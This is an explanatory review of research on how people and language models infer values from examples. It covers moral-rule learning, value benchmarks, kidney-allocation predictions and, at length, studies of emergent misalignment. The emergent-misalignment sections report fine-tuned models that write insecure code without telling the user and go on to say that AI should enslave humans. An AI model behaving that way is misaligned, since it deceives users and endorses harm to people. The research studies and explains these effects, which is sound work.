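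Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. An AI much more capable than people will have ways of influencing them that nobody has considered, and it will have to judge which of these are acceptable. People can't check each judgment, because they may not understand the case. Asking them what they think doesn't solve this, because the way the AI phrases the question can influence their answer. Carlsmith suggests that developers could leave many difficult questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until safe AI systems can help with them. He doubts that questions about manipulation can wait, because people would be relying on those systems for advice.

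## 2016 to 2025: which value people and models infer from examples

The most direct way to test whether models extend values differently from people is to show both the same examples and see which rule each infers. Psychologists have given people examples of invented rules, which nobody could know in advance, and recorded which rules they inferred. Computer scientists have given language models a similar task, but with different examples, so the results are hard to compare.

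### The size principle

Many moral rules forbid causing a harm but not allowing it. For example, "don't steal" doesn't oblige anyone to stop thieves. Adults rarely explain this distinction to children. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children in which explicit moral instruction was rare and mostly consisted of "no!" or "don't!". By analogy with Chomsky's argument about syntax, some researchers have concluded that people have an innate moral grammar.

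In 2016, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people could learn such distinctions from examples by following the size principle, which psychologists already used to explain how children learn words. The principle favors the narrowest rule that covers all the examples. If a rule covers k cases and each example is drawn at random from them, each example has a probability of 1/k under that rule. A rule that covers half as many cases doubles that probability, so n examples that fit both rules favor it over the wider rule by a factor of 2^n.

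Suppose a child visits a house with ten equally busy rooms, five upstairs, and sees the owner scold four people for eating, all upstairs. The rule "no eating upstairs" covers five rooms and gives each example a probability of 1/5, while "no eating indoors" gives it 1/10. The four examples therefore favor the narrower rule by a factor of 2^4, or 16. If the child considered both rules equally likely at first, the narrower one now has a probability of 16/17, or 94%, although nobody has said that eating downstairs is fine. This calculation assumes that the examples are random. If the owner never goes downstairs, the child can't tell from the scoldings whether eating is allowed there.

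A rule against causing an outcome is likewise narrower than a rule against causing or allowing it, so examples of people causing the outcome favor the narrower rule. But Ayars and Nichols report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred the narrower rule from a single example. If that rule covers half as many cases, one example only doubles its odds relative to the broader rule, so the participants probably favored rules about actions from the start.

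Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience could produce such a bias. Some participants first learned three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, and others learned three that forbade only causing it. When everyone then had to infer a new rule, those who had learned rules against allowing were more likely to think the new rule forbade allowing too. Learning three such rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the last study, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

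Ayars and Nichols suggest that people form a general expectation about rules from all the rules they have learned, most of which concern actions. The bias would then be learned, like the biases that models acquire from text. However, the studies show only that experience can shift the bias, not that experience created it.

### Rules for one group or for everyone

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle with 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two made-up groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

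The researchers varied the size of the group that committed the violations. If that group is a share b of the population, four violations favor a rule for that group alone over a rule for everyone by a factor of (1/b)^4. If the rule applied to all 100 islanders, it would be a strange coincidence for all four violations to come from a group of 20, but not from a group of 80. The last three columns of the table show how often people applied the rule to the other group, and how often a learner following only the size principle would.

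| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Factor favoring the narrow rule | Size principle alone | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 16 | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 2.4 | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults extended the rule less often when the group was small, as the principle predicts, but in every row they extended it more often than the principle alone would predict. Partington and colleagues infer that people reason as the principle describes but start with a bias toward rules that apply to everyone.

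But a single starting bias can't explain all three rows. To produce the adults' answers, the starting odds in favor of a rule that applies to everyone would have to be about 240 to 1 in the first row, 10 to 1 in the second and 2 to 1 in the third. Their answers fit much better if adults start with roughly even odds and give all four violations together less weight than a single violation should get under the principle. Some participants may have suspected that the experimenters hadn't chosen the violations at random, in which case the principle wouldn't apply.

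People also interpreted the same evidence differently. When the violations came from a group of 20, adults limited the rule to that group in 54% of the usable trials and applied it to everyone, including a purple visitor called a Zorg, in 24%. Among children in this condition, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group 66% of the time, and seven- and eight-year-olds did so 38% of the time.

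The size principle doesn't explain where the candidate rules come from, and this experiment made two of them obvious. Partington and colleagues note that defenders of an innate moral grammar, such as John Mikhail, point to much subtler principles that people acquire without instruction, like the duty to rescue. These defenders can accept that people choose between rules statistically and still hold that the candidate rules are innate.

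### Inferring how much each value counts

Moral decisions often set one value against another, so a learner has to infer how much each one counts. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a mathematical model of this. It represents a person's moral outlook as weights on six principles, which concern oneself, relatives, members of one's group, all people, people with whom one exchanges favors, and members of a wider cooperative community. Leaving aside personal likes and dislikes, the concern that person i has for another person j is

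concern(i, j) = Σ w_p × f_p(i, j)

where w_p is the weight that i gives to principle p, and f_p is 1 if the principle applies to the two people and 0 if it doesn't. People usually choose the action that does most for those they are concerned about, but sometimes make mistakes. A learner who watches their choices can use Bayes' rule to work back to the weights.

In this invented example, Ana and Ben both give all people a weight of 0.10. Ana gives relatives 0.25 and her own group 0.15, while Ben gives relatives 0.15 and his own group 0.25. The table shows how much concern each has for four people.

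| | Brother in the same group | Cousin abroad | Stranger in the same group | Stranger abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Ana and Ben both put their brother first and the stranger abroad last, so a child who sees only those choices can't tell Ana's values from Ben's. They differ when they must choose between the cousin abroad and the stranger from their own group. Once the child has learned how much weight Ana gives to kinship and to group membership, they can predict how she would treat a relative they have never seen her meet.

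Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored this model in computer simulations, without testing people. A simulated learner observed 500 to 2,000 decisions in a population of 20, and most of these decisions were made by its own relative and group. It quickly inferred these people's weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. Because it assumed that members of a group have similar weights, it could use evidence about one person to judge another. The simulation shows that someone who already knows which principles matter can learn such weights, but not that children learn them this way. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later drew on the same approach to learn from people's moral judgments, with the aim of building ethical self-driving cars.

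The model separates inferring other people's values from adopting them. Its learners move their own weights toward those of people they care about. They also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about individuals, so someone who grows fond of one member of another group may come to value the whole group more. This could explain how children in the same society come to hold different values. The model is also consistent with differences between societies, such as whether people see hiring a relative as corruption or as a duty.

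### Goal misgeneralization

AI researchers first studied a similar problem in agents that play games. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to run right instead of getting the coin, as intended.

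Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still plays competently in the new situation, but it pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The reward was correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin. But the agent started as an untrained network and had no other information about what its designers wanted. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it might infer the intended goal more accurately.

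### The Deep Value Benchmark

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a similar way. Their prompts describe a made-up user who repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants. In the examples, one value always appears with one surface feature, and the test question separates them. Six of the benchmark's eleven values are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice, and the other five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition. The surface features include whether the assistant addresses the user formally or informally.

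In one item, a user is choosing an assistant for legal work:

| | One assistant | The other assistant | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four examples | Avoids harming anyone and gives regular updates | Corrects past errors and gives updates only when needed | The one that avoids harm |
| Test question | Avoids harming anyone and gives updates only when needed | Corrects errors and gives frequent updates | For the model to predict |

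A model has followed the value if it predicts the assistant that avoids harm, and the surface feature if it predicts the assistant with frequent updates.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 12,000 such questions each. On average, the models followed the value in 30% of trials. The rate ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, all below the 50% expected from a model with no preference. Larger models did no better, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often.

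The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 40, which Ashkinaze and colleagues take to suggest that more examples didn't help the models. No number of such examples could have helped, because each one fits the value and the surface feature equally well, like the question about the chuckling zebra. The result is therefore a fairly clean measure of the models' acquired bias.

They also tried two changes to the prompt on a smaller set of questions. When the models had to write a 50-word rationale before answering, the rate fell to 25%, and the rationales often mentioned the surface features. When the prompt told the models to follow the user's underlying values and not their shallow preferences, the rate rose to 33%, but still no model reached 50%.

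### What the 30% can show

Ashkinaze and colleagues did three studies with people, but only to check the materials. In the first, 41 people rated the surface features, for instance on how shallow they were. In the second, 20 people learned which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice, and 91% of their predictions favored the option with that value. In the third, 21 people matched options to descriptions of their value and surface feature with 98% accuracy, though they could have done this from the surface feature alone.

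None of these people had to infer a value from examples and then answer a question that separated it from the surface feature, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%. People might follow the value 80% of the time, or do no better than the models. The benchmark supports the premise that bias determines which rule a model infers, but not the premise that this bias differs from people's. Giving a few hundred people the same questions would test the second premise inexpensively.

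The surface feature may also be the better guess. Users notice every day how often an assistant interrupts, while the difference between preventing harm and correcting errors is subtle. If surface features determined 70% of such choices in real life, the most accurate strategy would be to predict the surface feature every time, but a model that did this would score 0% on the benchmark. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the scores themselves.

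The legal item shows how hard the two can be to separate. In the examples, the assistant that avoids harm does so partly by checking information for potential problems. In the test question, the assistant meant to represent correcting errors looks for "potential communication errors", which sounds like avoiding harm. One of the examples also presents regular updates as a form of transparency, which many people would call a value. A model could therefore choose the assistant with frequent updates because it had inferred a value other than the intended one.

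This ambiguity affects the 33% as well, because the instruction to follow underlying values doesn't specify which value. The small improvement is still the strongest evidence that the models have a real weakness, since the instruction should settle what they are supposed to do. When Ashkinaze and colleagues named the value, in the same task they had given the 20 people, the models chose the option with that value 95% of the time. The models could evidently recognize a value in a description, but had difficulty working out from the examples which value mattered.

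The models followed some values more often than others, such as tradition in 51% of trials and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, in 42%. They were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and less likely to follow those they rated as popular. Respect for religion and traditional culture stands out in a description of office software, as a formal tone does. The models may prefer whatever is most noticeable in the text, whether it is a value or a surface feature. This fits the correlations, but nobody has shown that it causes them.

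The newest of the nine models came out in April 2025, and developers have released several generations since. None of the nine was built to reason at length before answering, so the poor result with a 50-word rationale is weak evidence about models built to do so. The models also had to predict what a user would choose, so the task tests how a model infers someone else's values, not which values the model acts on.

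### Twenty choices about kidneys

The examples in the Deep Value Benchmark leave the answer open, but those in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) contain useful evidence. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 132 people each made 40 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Dickerson and colleagues showed language models 20 of a person's choices and had them predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted two simple programs to the 20 choices the models had seen.

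| | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 54% |
| Average of all eight models | 59% | 58% |
| Decision tree | | 77% |
| Small neural network | | 82% |

Guessing at random would give 50%. The simple programs found information about the person in the 20 choices, but on average the choices did not improve the language models' accuracy. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by more than two percentage points.

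GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did worse with the examples than without them, so at least part of the problem must be that they used the examples badly. A strong bias about who deserves a kidney could keep a model from learning a person's views, but a model that just stuck to its own views would have done equally well either way. The simple programs also had an easier task, because they received only a few numbers and had no other explanations to consider.

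Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 30 choices from each of the 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's other ten. Accuracy rose from 58% to 77% for Qwen3-14B and from 56% to 72% for Gemma 3 27B, which had learned nothing from 20 choices in its prompt. But fine-tuning provided about 200 times as many examples and taught the models what these people tend to choose as a group, while prompting required them to predict one person from 20 choices. The result may therefore not conflict with Lampinen and Chaudhry's finding that models often generalize more flexibly from a prompt.

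People's answers to such questions vary. In a set of 14 choices between patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of models' answers, depending on the model. When the prompt offered the option of flipping a coin, people often took it and the models rarely did. Fine-tuning made the models choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

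The models usually agreed with the human majority when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect. They often departed from it when the considerations conflicted, for instance by treating a patient's criminal record as outweighing everything else. This is what we would expect if easy cases hide differences in values. But people also disagreed with each other about the hard cases, so a model that chose the minority answer still agreed with many people. The clearer difference was that the model chose that answer almost every time.

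Some of the models' priorities also depended on how the researchers asked. People generally put a patient's age ahead of drinking habits. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed this order when the prompt included their earlier answers, but put age first when asked each question separately. A fixed bias about values would not reverse this way, so a single set of answers is weak evidence of what a model values.

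## 2025 and 2026: narrow training that changes many values

In the Deep Value Benchmark, models had to predict someone else's choices. Fine-tuning is a more direct test of how models extend values, because it changes what the model itself does. If a developer trains a model on one kind of bad behavior, the examples fit both a model that behaves badly only in that way and one that behaves badly in general. The model's inductive bias determines which one the developer gets.

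### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw it didn't mention. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans.

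Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behavior that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples. On a set of questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers selected the questions, these rates don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

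Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. One model learned from secure code, another learned to comply with harmful requests, and a third learned from the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because the code was the same, which shows that the misalignment depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

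Training on data other than code can also have this effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, introduced datasets of narrow bad behavior, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues also got the effect with number sequences that featured numbers such as 666, and in that experiment it was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

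Few people expected this result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, recalls that the team asked people in a small survey to predict the result, and they did not expect it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts in a pre-registered survey also failed to predict it, and take this as a sign of how poorly researchers understand models' inductive biases.

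The survey is weaker evidence that those biases differ from people's. The experts were predicting how a language model would behave after training. If they had been asked about a person who hides security flaws in other people's code, they might well have said that person is probably dishonest in other ways too.

### A narrow solution and a general one

Soligo and colleagues asked why training leads to the general solution. When they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on medical questions about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. To find out whether the model could learn the first behavior without the second, they added a penalty:

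total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × divergence from the original model on other topics

The divergence is zero when the two models' next-token probabilities match, and it grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how heavily the divergence is weighted. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore represent the narrow solution.

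Without the penalty, it was hard to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it generally misaligned. Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other topics still produced general misalignment when only a sixth of the data was bad. The misalignment disappeared at a ratio of 1 to 12, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. When the penalty was too weak, some models still learned the general solution, but not strongly enough for it to show in their answers. They gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the weight changes learned in training.

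The team then compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the weights. To measure efficiency, the team scaled each learned change to a range of sizes and recorded the training loss at each size. Fine-tuning moves away from the existing weights in small steps, so it is likely to find a solution that needs only a small change.

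Stability is how well a solution survives random disturbance. The researchers replaced the learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is a random change at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for instance, the result contains 0.8 of the learned change and 0.6 of the random one. They then checked how fast the loss rose as ε increased.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
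| Bad advice on medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Lowest loss on the training data | lower | higher |
| Size of the weight change at that loss | usually smaller | usually larger |
| Rise in loss for the same amount of noise | slower | faster |

The ranking was the same whether the researchers trained a single added vector or a much larger set of weights. In another test, they trained a model to the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training on the same bad medical advice. The model drifted back to the general solution and became misaligned on other topics. Because the examples had not changed, the drift directly shows an inductive bias acting on values.

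However, the general solution fitted the training data slightly better. In principle, a model that behaved badly on all medical questions and no others would fit just as well, since all the examples are medical, but training didn't find one.

The reason may be that a narrow solution has to recognize medical questions, and rare failures to do so can add a lot to the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general solution always gives the next token of bad advice a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. The narrow solution gives it 0.55 in 97% of cases, but in the other 3% it fails to recognize the topic and gives it 0.001. Its average loss is 0.97 × 0.60 + 0.03 × 6.91, or 0.79, which is higher than the general solution's even though it does better in 97% of cases. The weak point of this explanation is that language models are very good at telling whether a question is about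 medicine, and when in doubt they could assume that it is.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They were looking for a better solution, one that matched another run's training loss but stayed better aligned on other topics. They found no meaningful difference between runs. This supports Soligo and colleagues, though it covers only one model and one dataset.

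The bias is mostly acquired. The training procedure creates a preference for small weight changes, but what the model has already learned determines which behaviors need only a small change. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution also has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant can't be the whole cause.

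### A strange generalization or a judgment of character

Giving bad medical advice seems unrelated to wanting to rule the world, so one reading is that the models generalize as no person would. A nurse who learns an outdated treatment doesn't come to want power over humanity. If this reading is right, the spread of misalignment should depend on similarities that mean little to people, such as the layout of an answer, and not much on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them.

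Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a different reading. During pretraining, they argue, a language model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems in stories. Later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on a response y to an input x, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The training makes the Assistant more like that character. In the form of Bayes' rule,

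P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

A character who hides security flaws but is otherwise kind and honest has a very low starting probability, because hardly anyone like that appears in human text. Evans makes the same point in the interview. A generally malicious character is much easier to find.

This reading predicts the result of the third control, since writing insecure code on request isn't evidence of bad character. It can also explain why stronger models become more misaligned. Evans suggests that to infer malice from the examples, a model has to notice the flaw and realize that the user didn't ask for it and may not spot it.

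Some of the best evidence for the persona selection model comes from experiments unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Someone who found those bird names in an unsigned letter would also guess that the letter was old. In another experiment, a model learned from written statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

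The two readings compare the model with people in different roles. The nurse is acquiring a habit, while the reader of the letter is judging someone else by that person's habit. A person can conclude that a colleague is malicious without becoming malicious. But if Marks and colleagues are right, a model's conclusions about the Assistant shape how the Assistant behaves. The model could therefore make the same inference a person would and still be changed by it in a way that a human learner would not be.

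How human the inference is depends partly on base rates. Careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose there are 100 incompetent programmers for every saboteur, and both always write insecure code. Then 6,000 insecure programs leave the odds at 100 to 1 for incompetence, and a sensible judge of character would expect more bad code but not praise for dictators. The odds change only if something else in the examples points to sabotage. If the code is otherwise skillful, and a saboteur is twice as likely as an incompetent programmer to write each such program, seven programs outweigh the base rate, because 2^7 is 128. The persona selection model should therefore predict less malice after training on code that is clumsy throughout, a prediction that experiments could disprove.

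### Tests of the two readings

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona reading. They took 822 user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way and used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

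That figure makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. Still, the pattern appeared in all twelve combinations and across many layers, so distance clearly matters. The pattern also agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that questions in the format of the training data get the worst answers.

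Format also matters in training. Li and colleagues rewrote some of the datasets, such as by turning wrong advice about donating blood into a function with the same error. These format changes cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. A defender of the persona reading could explain the blood donation case by saying that a wrong function looks like a bug, while telling a patient the same thing looks like bad faith. That doesn't explain another of their datasets, in which the assistant merely expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the function returned the same sentence.

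Training on the dataset of unpopular tastes also causes misalignment. This is a problem for any form of the persona reading, because few people would take a liking for bad recorder music as a sign of malice. Yet in one model, this dataset changed the activations in a very similar direction to bad medical advice, with a cosine of 0.80. Perhaps the model infers a provocateur who enjoys annoying people. But if researchers can always find a suitable character after the fact, the theory predicts very little.

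Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets share a single internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found that this holds only for some datasets. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Evidently, not every dataset causes misalignment through the same direction. This is consistent with the persona selection model, in which different deeds can suggest different characters, such as a malicious one or a sarcastic one.

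Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation mainly by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with models told to be evil and models shown eight evil answers in the prompt. They reasoned that if the fine-tuning had produced an evil persona, all three kinds of model should behave alike. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure-code data and the harmfulness of the answer.

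| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The methods differ on average (−0.75, −0.08 and 0.43), but for Olmo, telling the model to be evil gave the same pattern as fine-tuning it. The other prompted models vary so widely that there is no typical "evil persona" pattern to compare with. The table does rule out the idea that fine-tuning replaces the Assistant with one villain who answers everything, but Evans doesn't claim that. He describes a mixture in which sometimes the old helpful character answers and sometimes one of several bad ones does. If prompts that resemble the training data are more likely to bring out a bad character, then both distance from the training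 data and character affect the answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the pattern comes from pretraining. If fine-tuning brings back characters learned in pretraining, the fine-tuned model might give harmful answers to the same questions that the pretrained model answered badly. On 1,414 everyday questions, the average correlation between how badly the pretrained and fine-tuned models answered was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. This is a weak test of the persona reading, because a pretrained model's answers average over all its characters, while fine-tuning is supposed to select a few. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted more, 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards.

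A language model wrote most of the training datasets, often under instructions to be subtly harmful, so the fine-tuned model might only be recovering those instructions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained on answers that people had posted online to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, so the effect doesn't require machine-written data. The most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, though less. Since nothing about a well-liked chemistry answer suggests a bad character, part of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may be the loss of earlier safety training, which further training of almost any kind can wear away.

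*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily a surface feature such as response length can mislead researchers. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the researchers could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. A person's opinion of someone's character would hardly depend on how long that person's answers were.

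Of the two readings, only judgments of character explain why the same insecure code is harmless when a user asks for it, and only similarity of format explains the effects of response length or of good chemistry answers. The follow-up studies count most heavily against the view that models judge character just as people do. They are consistent with a weaker view, in which a model infers a character from some cues that a person would use and others that a person would ignore. Nobody has yet shown people the same training examples and asked what else they would expect from whoever wrote them, so how much each kind of cue contributes is unknown.

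### Training on one value at a time

Most developers try to teach good values, and this training also changes traits it doesn't target. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less accurate. To map such effects, they took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding a preachy tone. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 values and scored every copy on all 66.

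They repeated this with four open models and two training methods. One method taught a model to prefer whichever of two responses better expressed the value, and the other to imitate responses that expressed the value. They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. A language model rated how well each response served a value, and the average rating over all scenarios involving that value gave an adherence between 0 and 1.

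The score for a pair of values compares adherence to the second value before training on the first (a) and after it (a′):

- If adherence rises, the score is (a′ − a) / (1 − a), the share of the possible improvement that took place.
- If it falls, the score is (a′ − a) / a, which is negative and gives the share of the original adherence that was lost.

In a hypothetical example, a model is trained to give honest feedback on creative work and tested on respecting users' autonomy, which here means voicing any concerns and then helping with the approach the user has chosen. Its adherence to autonomy was 0.60 before training. If adherence rises to 0.70, the score is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so training on honesty has closed a quarter of the gap to full adherence. If it falls to 0.45 because the model keeps arguing with the user, the score is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25. A score of −1 would mean the model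 no longer respects autonomy at all.

Training on one value had large effects on others. For one of the models, the average score was 0.33 on the trained value, and the average absolute score on other values was 0.18. The worst score was −0.79, which means that in one case, training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

Liu and colleagues then asked which pairs of values would affect each other. They used a standard program to measure how similar the written descriptions of two values were, and ranked the pairs by similarity. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ranking by actual spread. Similarity between two values, at least as such a program measures it, is of almost no use in predicting whether training on one will change the other.

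Measurements of the model's internal activations predicted this spread better. For each value, the researchers recorded activations on responses that supported the value and on responses that opposed it, and took the difference between the averages. When two values had similar differences, training on one was more likely to strengthen the other. The best measures of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45. Even a perfect measure of similarity could only have reached 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might affect respect for autonomy more than training on respect for autonomy affects honesty.

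Liu and colleagues also trained 64 models on six values each, then put a response that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models recovered more often when their six values were similar by the internal measure (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity of the descriptions again predicted little (0.12). A developer who chooses values by reading a list of them may therefore misjudge which combinations a model will return to after a violation.

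The pattern of spread was much the same across models. The correlation between any two models' tables of scores was between 0.87 and 0.94 with the same training method, and between 0.58 and 0.69 with different methods. The models may have acquired similar biases about values from similar text, but all the models trained with a given method also learned from the same examples. If the examples of honest feedback were also blunter or shorter than the alternatives, every model would learn that too, and it would look like a link between values. The lower agreement between methods, which used different examples, suggests that the data account for some of the pattern.

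Liu and colleagues collected no human judgments, so their results don't show whether people would connect the same values. The figure of 0.05 compares models with a program that measures the similarity of texts, and people use more than text similarity to connect values. Many would guess that someone who tries hard to be warm will sometimes flatter, though "warm" and "dishonest" aren't similar in meaning. Researchers could ask people to imagine someone who always acts on one value, have them rate how likely that person is to act on another, and compare the ratings with the scores. A correlation well above 0.45 would mean that people can predict much of the spread, and a correlation near zero would be the clearest evidence so far that models connect values in ways that people don't.

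## 2024 to 2026: attempts to give models human-like biases

Developers who find that a model extends values differently from people can try to change its bias or train it on more informative examples. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, changing the bias changes the starting odds, while adding examples changes the evidence. Informative examples help only with distinctions that someone has thought of, but a better bias might also help with others. To show that a method changed a model's bias, researchers have to train the model on the same examples with and without first applying the method, and check whether it generalizes differently.

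### Transferring a prior into a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a network a bias they had chosen in advance. They started from a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" defines the language containing AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The Bayesian model builds rules from a few basic operations and gives rules with fewer operations a higher starting probability. It can learn many patterns from ten or fewer strings, but it is far too slow to learn English.

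McCoy and Griffiths transferred this preference to an LSTM as follows:

1. Draw a formal language at random from the Bayesian model's starting probabilities, so that simple languages come up most often.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings of that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings of the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy trained in the same way would make fewer errors.
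5. Repeat with new languages, for 25,000 rounds in all.

This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Suppose a network has a single weight whose best value is 8 for one language and 12 for another, and each training step moves the weight half of the remaining distance. If the weight starts at 0, one step takes it to 4 or 6, which is still 4 or 6 away from the best value. Meta-learning moves the starting value to 10, so one step takes the weight to 9 or 11, only 1 away. The new start is worse for a language whose best value is −20, because after one step the weight is 15 away instead of 10.

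On 56 formal languages, the meta-trained LSTM needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to their children. The meta-trained network's perplexity was only slightly lower (19.66 against 19.75), as expected with plenty of data to override a bias. In a preprint of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported a larger gap (51.2 against 57.4) for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text. The meta-trained network also did better on most kinds of repeated structure, as in "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

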